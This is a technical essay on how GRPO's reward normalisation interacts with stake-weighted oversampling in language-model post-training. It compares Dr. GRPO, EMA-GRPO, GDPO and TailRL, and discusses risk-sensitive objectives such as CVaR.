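Normalisation also enlarges trivial differences. If all four answers fail and one earns a tenth of a cent for neat formatting, that answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents this in language-model agents that received a small bonus for predictions at each step. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus could supply most of the variation, and normalisation stretched it into advantages of 5 to 9. Making the bonus smaller didn't help, because normalisation cancelled its coefficient. Random noise in the rewards is amplified in the same way. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the lower bound on the variance of a prompt's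 gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

### What the division does to oversampling

Scaling down the rewards of oversampled cases, as Christiano proposes, has no effect under GRPO. The argument below is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental result.

Suppose prompt x has natural frequency p, a correct answer earns S dollars, a wrong one earns nothing, and the model answers correctly with probability u. The expected reward is S × u, so the gradient of the total reward is

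Σ p × S × ∇u

In a large group, σ is close to S√(u(1 − u)). GRPO's average update for the prompt is therefore

S∇u / (S√(u(1 − u))) = ∇u / √(u(1 − u))

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives an equivalent expression for rewards of 0 and 1. If the training process now draws prompts from a proposal q and multiplies their rewards by p/q, that weight cancels just as S did, and the whole update is

Σ q × ∇u / √(u(1 − u))

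Neither the stakes nor the importance weight appears in it. Only q does, so each prompt is weighted by the oversampling factor q/p when it should be weighted by S. With natural sampling, a $10,000 prompt counts as much as a $1 prompt. Making q proportional to p × S restores the weighting by stakes, apart from the factor 1/√(u(1 − u)), which depends on how hard the prompt is. Any other choice of q gives a different objective.

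For example, suppose there are 10,000 prompts worth $1 for every prompt worth $10,000, and they are otherwise alike. Each kind holds half the value. An ordinary policy gradient with correct weights gives each kind half the influence whatever the oversampling factor is, but GRPO does not:

| Oversampling of the $10,000 prompt | Its share of influence under GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 100 times | 1% |
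| 10,000 times | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99% |

Without working weights, a wrong guess about stakes changes the objective instead of only adding noise. Guessing ten times too high gives a decision ten times too much influence. In the six-range example, overestimating the top range by a factor of 100 would give it about 95% of the influence instead of 17%. A defensive mixture also distorts the objective. Drawing a tenth of the episodes at natural frequencies would raise the bottom range's share of the influence from 17% to 24%.

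The difficulty factor is the smaller problem, because its effect is small next to a factor of 10,000 in stakes. In very large groups, it is 2 for a prompt that the model gets right half the time and about 10 for one that it gets right 1% or 99% of the time, a ratio of five. The ratio between a 1% prompt and a 50% prompt falls to about 1.9 in groups of 16, about 1.4 in groups of eight and only 1.07 in groups of four, because most small groups for a 1% prompt contain no success and contribute nothing.

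A slightly different proposal distribution would also remove the factor. If q is proportional to p × S√(u(1 − u)), the frequency times the standard deviation of the reward in dollars, the square roots cancel and leave exactly Σ p × S × ∇u. GRPO's divisor then serves as the importance weight. This q reduces noise the most when the gradients of log π have similar lengths across all prompts.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) comes closest to a test. Its IS-GRPO algorithm draws each prompt in proportion to an estimate of its reward's standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation within the group. The estimate starts at ½, the largest possible value for rewards of 0 and 1, so that training is likely to try every prompt at least once. After each group of eight answers, the algorithm moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward √(û(1 − û)), where û is the share of correct answers.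 Because a correct answer always earns 1, the algorithm tests the cancellation only for differences in difficulty, not in stakes.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Every Question Has Its Own Value*, put unequal stakes into the reward. They trained on exam-style questions with explicit value labels and report better results than with correctness-only rewards across several algorithms. This supports putting stakes into the reward but doesn't test the derivation. A value that only multiplies the reward for a correct answer would cancel under GRPO's divisor, so it could help only if the algorithm keeps the reward's scale or the value enters in some other way.

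### Keeping a multiplier that GRPO would cancel

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give each prompt its own reward multiplier for a reason unrelated to stakes. They wanted models to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, and showed that this amounts to ordinary training with each prompt's reward multiplied by

k(1 − u*)^(k−1)

where u* is the success rate the finished policy will have. With k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 for a prompt that the policy will solve 10% of the time and 0.004 for one that it will solve 90% of the time. By the same algebra as for stakes, GRPO's divisor would erase this 729-fold difference, while an algorithm without the divisor would keep it.

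Matrenok and colleagues also give an alternative that leaves the rewards unchanged. Many training runs include a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The best policy then depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so dividing β by a number changes that policy in the same way as multiplying the reward by it. An engineer could therefore account for stakes by giving a $10,000 prompt a much weaker penalty than a $1 prompt. However, this changes how far the model may eventually move on each prompt, not the strength of each update, and many recent training recipes have no such penalty.

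### The dispute over the divisor

Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed the simplest change in 2025, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. It drops the divisor:

A_i = r_i − μ

Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by σ because, as Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) explain in *GoLongRL*, the division favours very easy and very hard prompts, where nearly all answers get the same reward and σ is small. The change was not motivated by stakes. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer when half the group succeeds. Under Dr. GRPO the two advantages are 0.94 and 0.5. Dr. GRPO also divides by a constant where GRPO divides by the length of each answer.

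Dropping the divisor restores the ordinary policy gradient, so the average update for a prompt is again S∇u, up to a constant, and importance weights work as Christiano intended. But high-stakes prompts can again dominate the gradient. The two prompts in the example now have advantages of ±0.5 and ±5,000. In a batch with one $10,000 prompt and 127 similar $1 prompts, the $10,000 prompt supplies about 99% of the gradient, and gradient clipping then shrinks the other prompts' contributions along with it. Dr. GRPO therefore needs oversampling and scaled-down rewards if stakes vary this much.

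The effect of dropping the divisor in ordinary training depends on the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it gave better and more varied answers when a reward model supplied noisy scores, because division amplifies the noise when scores are close together. Dropping it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

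Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneThinker*, object that Dr. GRPO only moves the imbalance. They trained one model with 8 billion parameters on image and video tasks with very different rewards. An answer to a mathematics question is right or wrong, while a box drawn around an object earns a score for how well it overlaps the correct box, and such scores vary over a smaller range. Without a divisor, the mathematics dominates. Their method, EMA-GRPO, keeps running averages of the rewards and squared rewards in each task, much as PopArt does for value targets:

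m₁ ← 0.99 m₁ + 0.01 × mean(R)

m₂ ← 0.99 m₂ + 0.01 × mean(R²)

σ_task = √(m₂ − m₁²)

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ_task

The mean μ still comes from the group, but all prompts in a task share a divisor. Feng and colleagues compared the three methods on benchmarks for six kinds of task:

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Finding a moment in a video | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
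| Finding an object in an image | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Finding both the moment and the object | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Segmentation | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

GRPO beats Dr. GRPO in three of their six comparisons and loses the other three, which suggests that neither imbalance is clearly worse. On every task, EMA-GRPO beats the better of the two by 1.0 to 5.2 points.

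### Deriving a divisor for each task

Lv and colleagues reached a similar method by asking what determines the size of a task's gradient. They trained models to work with long documents on nine kinds of task, each with its own measure of success. For a single prompt without a divisor, the squared length of the gradient obeys

‖∇J‖² ≤ E[(r − μ)² × ‖∇ log π‖²]

If the length of ∇ log π varies little, the right-hand side is roughly proportional to σ², the variance of the reward among answers to that prompt. They average this variance over the prompts in a task and take the square root:

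σ_task = √(mean of σ² over the task's prompts)

The divisor in EMA-GRPO instead pools all the rewards in a task, so it also includes differences in difficulty between prompts. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of a task's prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. The pooled standard deviation is 0.5, but the standard deviation within each prompt is 0.3. Pooling would reduce this task's advantages to 60% of the size that Lv and colleagues intend.

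The new divisor treated the nine tasks more evenly, as measured by the average size of the advantages in each task. The spread between tasks, as a fraction of the mean, was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO and 0.18 with the new divisor. Performance improved only slightly. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0 with the new method, with a gain of 4.5 points on questions about large collections of documents and a loss of 2.0 on a retrieval test. The new method also included a second step that gives more weight to successes on hard prompts, so the gain can't be credited to the divisor alone. With two other settings of that step, the average fell below GRPO's. Better training data had produced a much larger gain, from 53.0 to 62.2.

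A divisor for each task treats stakes differently depending on where the task boundaries lie. If the $1 and $10,000 prompts are equally common, the advantages are:

| Divisor | $1 prompt | $10,000 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's own σ (GRPO) | ±1 | ±1 |
| None (Dr. GRPO) | ±0.5 | ±5,000 |
| σ_task, both prompts in one task | ±0.00014 | ±1.4 |
| σ_task, prompts in separate tasks | ±1 | ±1 |

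The ratio of 10,000 to one is preserved only within a task. A developer who treats invoices as one task and legal contracts as another would keep the difference in value between a small contract and a large one, but lose the difference between invoices and contracts. This is reasonable if every task should have equal influence, which is the goal in both papers.

Rescaling the rewards beforehand can't replace changing the divisor. In *MedGRPO*, Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical videos from several datasets. Training collapsed until they passed each dataset's scores through an S-shaped curve centred on that dataset's median score. They attribute the collapse to higher rewards on the easier datasets. But their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which already removes any difference in level or scale between datasets.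 The curve must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing the spacing between the scores of good and bad answers to the same prompt.

### Normalising each part of a reward

A single answer can earn several rewards, such as one for being correct and another for using the right format. The usual practice is to add them up and apply GRPO to the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. With two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1, the totals could be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases, so satisfying both requirements counts for no more than satisfying one.

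Their method normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A_k = (r_k − μ_k) / σ_k for each reward k

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

It then subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before that last step, an answer that beats the other on both rewards has an advantage of 1.41, and one that beats it on a single reward has 0.71.

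Liu and colleagues tested this by teaching a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, and averaged five runs of each method:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the divisor | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the divisor, the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward. On competition mathematics with a limit on answer length, GDPO scored 2.3 to 6.3 points higher than GRPO on the AIME exam, depending on the model.

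GDPO handles unequal stakes worse than GRPO does. Suppose one of two answers earns $10,000 for being correct and the other earns one cent for its format. GRPO normalises the sum of the rewards, so it gives the first answer the higher score. GDPO normalises each reward separately. With equal weights, it gives the first answer +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for format, and the second the reverse. Both totals are zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. The engineer could correct this by setting the weights w in dollars, but the weight for correctness would still be the same for every prompt, whether a correct answer is worth $10,000 or $1.

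Changing the weights between rewards can also have less effect than expected. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The length limit was so much easier to learn than the mathematics that the model satisfied it anyway. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, though more of the model's answers exceeded the limit.

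### Equal advantages, unequal gradients

All these divisors act on advantages, so they can equalise the influence of tasks only if similar advantages produce similar gradients. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that this condition does not hold. They used ordinary GRPO to train three models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on two mixtures of tasks. One combined programming, mathematics, questions about financial tables and a number puzzle called Countdown. The other combined two sets of hard mathematics problems with basic arithmetic. Each task was equally likely to be selected.

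Noise makes the measured squared length of a gradient too large on average, because it adds length in every direction. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half, computed a gradient from each half and took the dot product of the two, so that the independent noise averaged out. To save computation, they did this only for the model's last attention block.

In the first mixture, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In the second, the squared gradient for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks, so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long. Because all tasks shared one learning rate, arithmetic trained as if its rate were up to 5.7 times as high.

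The larger gradients didn't bring more learning. Wu and colleagues measured learning at a given step as the average reward over a window of steps after it minus the average over an equally long window before it. Programming had the largest gradients in its mixture but among the smallest gains. Arithmetic gained the least of the three tasks in its mixture during the second half of training.

No simple statistic explained the difference in gradient size between tasks. Within a task, larger advantages came with larger gradients, but the same average advantage produced much larger gradients for financial questions than for mathematics. Prompt length didn't explain the difference, because gradients were large both for financial questions, which had the longest prompts at about 1,160 tokens (words or pieces of words), and for arithmetic, which had the shortest at about 105. Success rates and answer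 length didn't explain it either.

Curvature partly explains this. If a task's loss is (c/2)θ², where θ is the distance from the best setting, its gradient is cθ, and the squared gradient divided by the possible improvement is 2c. So if two tasks have the same room for improvement but one loss curves 33 times as sharply, its squared gradient is 33 times as large. Within one task, c stays roughly the same, so a shrinking gradient does mean that less remains to be learned.

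### Sampling by gradient size

Wu and colleagues then drew tasks with larger gradients more often, using

q_i ∝ exp(‖g_i‖ / 0.01)

with a minimum of 10% for each task. Average test scores fell in five of six comparisons:

| Model | Mixed tasks, equal sampling | Mixed tasks, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
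| Llama 3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Most of these differences are small, and another result suggests how much scores can vary by chance. Replacing 0.01 with 0.1 made the sampling nearly identical to equal sampling, but the Llama model's average on the mixed tasks still fell from 46.6 to 43.7. The experiment therefore shows no benefit from sampling by gradient size and provides only weak evidence of harm. Wu and colleagues interpret it the same way.

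The result from Wu and colleagues does not refute the rule that the least noisy proposal samples cases in proportion to frequency times gradient length. That rule includes an importance weight, but their method does not, so tasks with large gradients gained influence twice, from the gradient and from the extra draws. The rule also uses the gradient length of individual cases, including noise, while they measured the average gradient of a whole task with the noise removed.

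Their findings do weaken the case for two shortcuts. The first treats a large gradient as a sign that a task is worth more practice. A $1 arithmetic task could then take training time from a $10,000 task whose loss curves less. The second uses advantages or reward variance as an easily computed substitute for gradient length across tasks. The divisor that Lv and colleagues derive depends on this substitution, and so does any simplification of the optimal proposal that leaves out the length of ∇ log π. Both work better within a single task.

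Unequal gradients do not by themselves mean the objective is wrong, however. The gradient of the total reward is the sum of the gradients of the tasks' rewards, and a task contributes more when a small change in the parameters alters its reward more. Rescaling the gradients to equal size would even out the pace of learning, but it would also change how the model trades one task off against another when they conflict.

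### Which divisor developers use

Published training methods no longer all use GRPO's original divisor. DeepSeek-V3.2 drops it (Liu et al.). QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long documents, divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each type of task (Lv et al.). AgentRL, a system for training agents on several tasks at once, subtracts each task's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation of that task's advantages (Hu et al.). If GRPO's own division is applied first, it removes the differences in stakes between individual prompts before AgentRL's step.

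Ordinary GRPO's original divisor also remains in use. Lv and colleagues trained their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, with it and kept their own divisor for the smaller one. A developer who adds dollar values to the rewards therefore has to check the advantage formula. With DeepSeek's version, the values would reach the gradient at full size. With QwenLong's, their differences would be preserved only within each task, and with ordinary GRPO, the values would have no effect.

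## Which total should training preserve?

A developer who keeps dollar values at full size in the gradient preserves total dollars as the training objective. Clipping, per-task scaling and GRPO's divisor each replace that total with a different one, often unintentionally. But the dollar total is worth preserving only if dollars measure what matters and adding them is the right way to combine results across decisions.

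### What a user would pay

Christiano's essay measures the stakes of a decision against a *yardstick*, such as adding a dollar to the user's bank account. The stakes of a choice between two actions are the number of dollars that would make the user indifferent between them.

The amount a user would pay understates the stakes when the decision is worth more to them than they can afford. Someone with $5,000 can't pay more than that to save a leg. For users who value each extra dollar less than the last, Christiano suggests asking what chance of getting the better action is worth as much to them as a guaranteed dollar. The stakes are one divided by that chance. For example, if a one-in-a-million chance of saving the leg is worth a dollar, the stakes are a million.

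The unit can even determine whether rare decisions matter. Suppose stakes in dollars, S, follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, but their value to the user, V, grows only as the square root of S. Then

P(V > v) = P(S > v²) ∝ v^(-2)

With a tail exponent of 2, decisions below $1 in the six-range example would account for about 90% of the value instead of a third, and an engineer could mostly ignore the $10,000 decisions.

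For one user with one fixed set of preferences, switching from dollars to cents changes nothing. A problem arises when training has to combine several possible sets of preferences, because money, or whatever else the stakes are measured in, may be worth more under some than under others.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that a dollar is worth one unit of whatever the user cares about, and a 1% chance that it is worth only 0.001 units. Action A is better by 10 units in the first case, and action B is better by 10 units in the second. Weighted by probability, A's advantage is 9.9 units and B's is 0.1, so A is the better choice. But 10 units equal $10 in the first case and $10,000 in the second, so in dollars A's weighted advantage is $9.90 and B's is $100. An agent that compares dollars would therefore choose B because of a 1% chance that dollars are nearly worthless. Shah raised the same worry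 in the comment under the essay.

Christiano's remedy is to measure stakes in a broader basket of goods, such as a minute of the user's time plus 0.1% of the day's income. Suppose the basket in the example is a dollar plus a minute, and the minute is worth half a unit in both cases. The stakes are then about 6.7 baskets in the first case and 20 in the second, and A wins by 6.6 to 0.2. Christiano also suggests that common sense about a decision's importance may work better than any precisely defined basket.

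### A rich user and a poor user

When many users share a model, the unit used to measure value also determines how much each user counts. Christiano mentions a speech system with limited capacity, which has to favour some accents over others. Suppose a rich user earns $1,000 in an eight-hour day and a poor user earns $50. Accurate transcription is worth 1% of a day's income to each, and each values a minute of their time at what they earn in a minute.

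| | Rich user | Poor user |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay for accurate transcription | $10 | $0.50 |
| Value of a minute plus 0.1% of the day's income | $3.08 | $0.154 |
| Stakes in baskets | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If stakes are measured in dollars, one rich user outweighs 19 poor ones, so a network that can learn only one accent may learn the rich user's even if few people have it. Measuring in baskets counts the two users equally, so the network would learn the more common accent. Using baskets is also a value judgement, because it treats 1% of income as equally important to everyone. A company that charges by willingness to pay might prefer dollars, but a public hospital would have trouble defending that choice.

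### Three objectives and three policies

Suppose everyone agrees on dollars. A small network answers emails and negotiates contracts, which come up equally often, and it can learn one of three policies:

| Policy | Each email | Each contract | Average per decision | Equal-influence score | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $0.50 | $1,000 (80%) or −$500 (20%) | **$350.25** | 0.60 | −$500 |
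| Balanced | $1.00 | $600 (80%) or −$200 (20%) | $220.50 | **0.72** | −$200 |
| Safe | $0.60 | $300 | $150.30 | 0.45 | **$0.60** |

The equal-influence score divides email rewards by $1 and contract rewards by $1,000, the most that each task can pay, and averages the results. The last column is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at a level of 10%. As Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it, CVaR at level α is the average of the worst share α of outcomes:

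VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x(Z) dx

Each objective favours a different policy.

### The case for total value

Luck averages out over many independent decisions. After 1,000 decisions, the risky policy is ahead of the safe one by about $200,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $18,000. A user who can absorb the losses along the way will almost certainly end up richer with the risky policy.

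The argument is weaker when one loss limits what the user can do next. Mead and colleagues test their method on a betting game in which a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything every time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but 74% of games end with nothing.

Part of this problem comes from the unit used to measure value. If every doubling of the player's tokens is equally valuable, the best strategy is to bet 60% of them each time. Maximising the average value then makes the player cautious without a separate measure of risk.

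### The case for equal influence

Equal influence makes most sense when there is no common unit, as with points in different Atari games. On some views, two people's preferences have no common unit either. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) argues that dividing each person's preferences by their standard deviation is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". The paper applies the same method to competing moral theories.

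*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that normalising within each decision can produce circular choices. Normalising across all decisions avoids this problem. Suppose three users rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. When only two options are available, normalising within the decision makes every user's preference equally strong, so the majority wins. The system then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. GDPO, which normalises each part of a reward within a group of answers, would do the same with three equally weighted rewards and groups of two.

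Giving each party equal say also makes it possible to gain by lying about preferences. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on the same problem, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is open to such lying unless one party dictates the result. It is harder for people to exaggerate their preferences when they actually have to pay, but then the rich have an advantage again.

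For the emails and contracts, dollars already provide a common unit. Choosing the balanced policy costs about $130 per decision, so the developer needs a reason other than convenience to weight the tasks equally.

### The case for weighting bad outcomes

The best argument for CVaR is that it accounts for mistakes about probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that CVaR equals the expected result under the worst modelling errors within a fixed limit. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) defines that limit: an error can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At a level of 10%, the risky policy's losses could be ten times as common as the engineer thinks. They would then occur on every decision, which is why the policy's CVaR is −$500.

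This is a good reason for caution about rare decisions, whose frequency is hard to measure. But multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero, so CVaR doesn't protect against a kind of loss that the model leaves out entirely. Catastrophes also still need separate treatment.

High stakes can also have no effect on CVaR if the reward doesn't record missed opportunities as losses. In the six-range example, suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time at every scale and earns nothing when it fails. The worst 10% of outcomes are then the failures and the smallest successes, and a missed $10,000 counts as zero, just like a missed cent. Measuring each outcome as a shortfall from the best action fixes this. CVaR at a level of 1% then leaves out only failures that cost less than about five cents. Those failures make up about 12% of the total shortfall, so CVaR differs little from the ordinary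 total.

Standard CVaR training at a level of 5% discards all but the worst 5% of episodes, including successes that the policy could have learned from. Mead and colleagues keep every episode and cap its return at a value C. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. In the table, C is $0.60, and the average capped rewards are about −$49.51 for the risky policy, −$19.46 for the balanced one and $0.60 for the safe one.

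Capping large rewards can be a deliberate choice of objective. The clipping used for Atari is different because it also shrinks large losses. Nobody knows the right cap beforehand, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches.

### Risk aversion in language models

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a language model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. They compared it with models trained for a single α using the method from *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). In one test, models with about 70 million parameters continued film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the results were:

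| Model | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The ranking of the two fixed models reverses, as the theory predicts, but the standard deviations across five runs are around 0.2 to 0.26. On tests of harmful and toxic text, the model trained for α = 0.1 scored higher on both measures, so extra caution had no visible downside there.

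The objective takes the worst responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts as usual. It makes the model less likely to give an unusually bad answer to a particular prompt, but it doesn't make high-stakes prompts more common in training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) does change the sampling, but it draws low-reward outputs more often rather than high-stakes prompts.

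### Rare successes at the same task

A rare high reward can likewise come from a high-stakes situation or from an unusually good attempt at an ordinary one. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the unusually good attempts. Their method, TailRL, deliberately changes the objective to favour them. Let p(x, τ) be the chance that an attempt at task x earns more than τ, with rewards between 0 and 1. Then

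expected reward = ∫₀¹ p(x, τ) dτ

TailRL objective = ∫₀¹ log p(x, τ) dτ

The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so a reward level that the policy reaches 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight it has in ordinary training. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that this gradient also equals the sum, over all k, of 1/k times the gradient of the expected best reward in k attempts. TailRL therefore suits systems that can make many attempts and keep the best.

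In code, only the advantage changes. For N attempts at a task, the algorithm sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and computes

ω_i = ω_(i−1) + (r_i − r_(i−1)) / (N − i + 1)

starting from ω_0 = r_0 = 0. The advantage is ω_i minus the group's average ω. Each increase in reward is shared among the attempts that achieved it. With rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, three attempts share the first 0.2 and the best attempt keeps the remaining 0.8. The weights are 0, 0.067, 0.067 and 0.867, so the best attempt counts 13 times as much as a middling one instead of five times. After subtracting the average, the advantages are −0.25, −0.18, −0.18 and 0.62.

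Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, a method that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and has no divisor:

- In text mazes, TailRL learned from starting policies that found a shortest path only about once in 10,000 attempts, where GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably.
- When locating objects in images, TailRL with 16 attempts per image beat both methods with 1,024.
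- When choosing where to click on a screen, it matched RLOO's success rate over 1,024 attempts with only eight attempts for a 3-billion-parameter model and four for a 7-billion-parameter one. Success on a single attempt was similar to RLOO's.
- When rewriting programs to run faster, GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which earned a reliable reward of about 1. TailRL made more mistakes but reached an average reward of 2.92, and its best rewrites out of 1,024 ran 7.7 times as fast on average.

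In the programming test, TailRL also earned a higher ordinary average reward than GRPO and RLOO. Copying was therefore not the best policy even under the objective those two methods optimize, and they had stopped exploring too early.

TailRL assumes that the same attempt always earns the same reward. If rewards depend on luck, it can favour gambles that earn less on average. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing. Maximising expected reward means always choosing the first option. The full TailRL objective is highest when the policy chooses the second option about 56% of the time, which lowers the average reward from 0.5 to 0.28.

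Even when luck plays no part, TailRL doesn't solve the problem of rare high-stakes situations, because it still averages over tasks at their usual frequency. If a task pays S dollars for success and nothing for failure, and the policy succeeds with probability u, the gradient on the original dollar scale is S∇u/u. The update from a $10,000 task is therefore still 10,000 times as large as the update from an equally difficult $1 task. Rescaling each task's rewards to between 0 and 1 would remove S from the gradient, which GRPO also does.

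However, TailRL could be combined with Christiano's oversampling. TailRL's advantages grow in proportion to the rewards, so scaling down the rewards of oversampled tasks would have the intended effect, unlike under GRPO. The factor 1/u would remain, and the combined method would preserve TailRL's total instead of the expected number of dollars.
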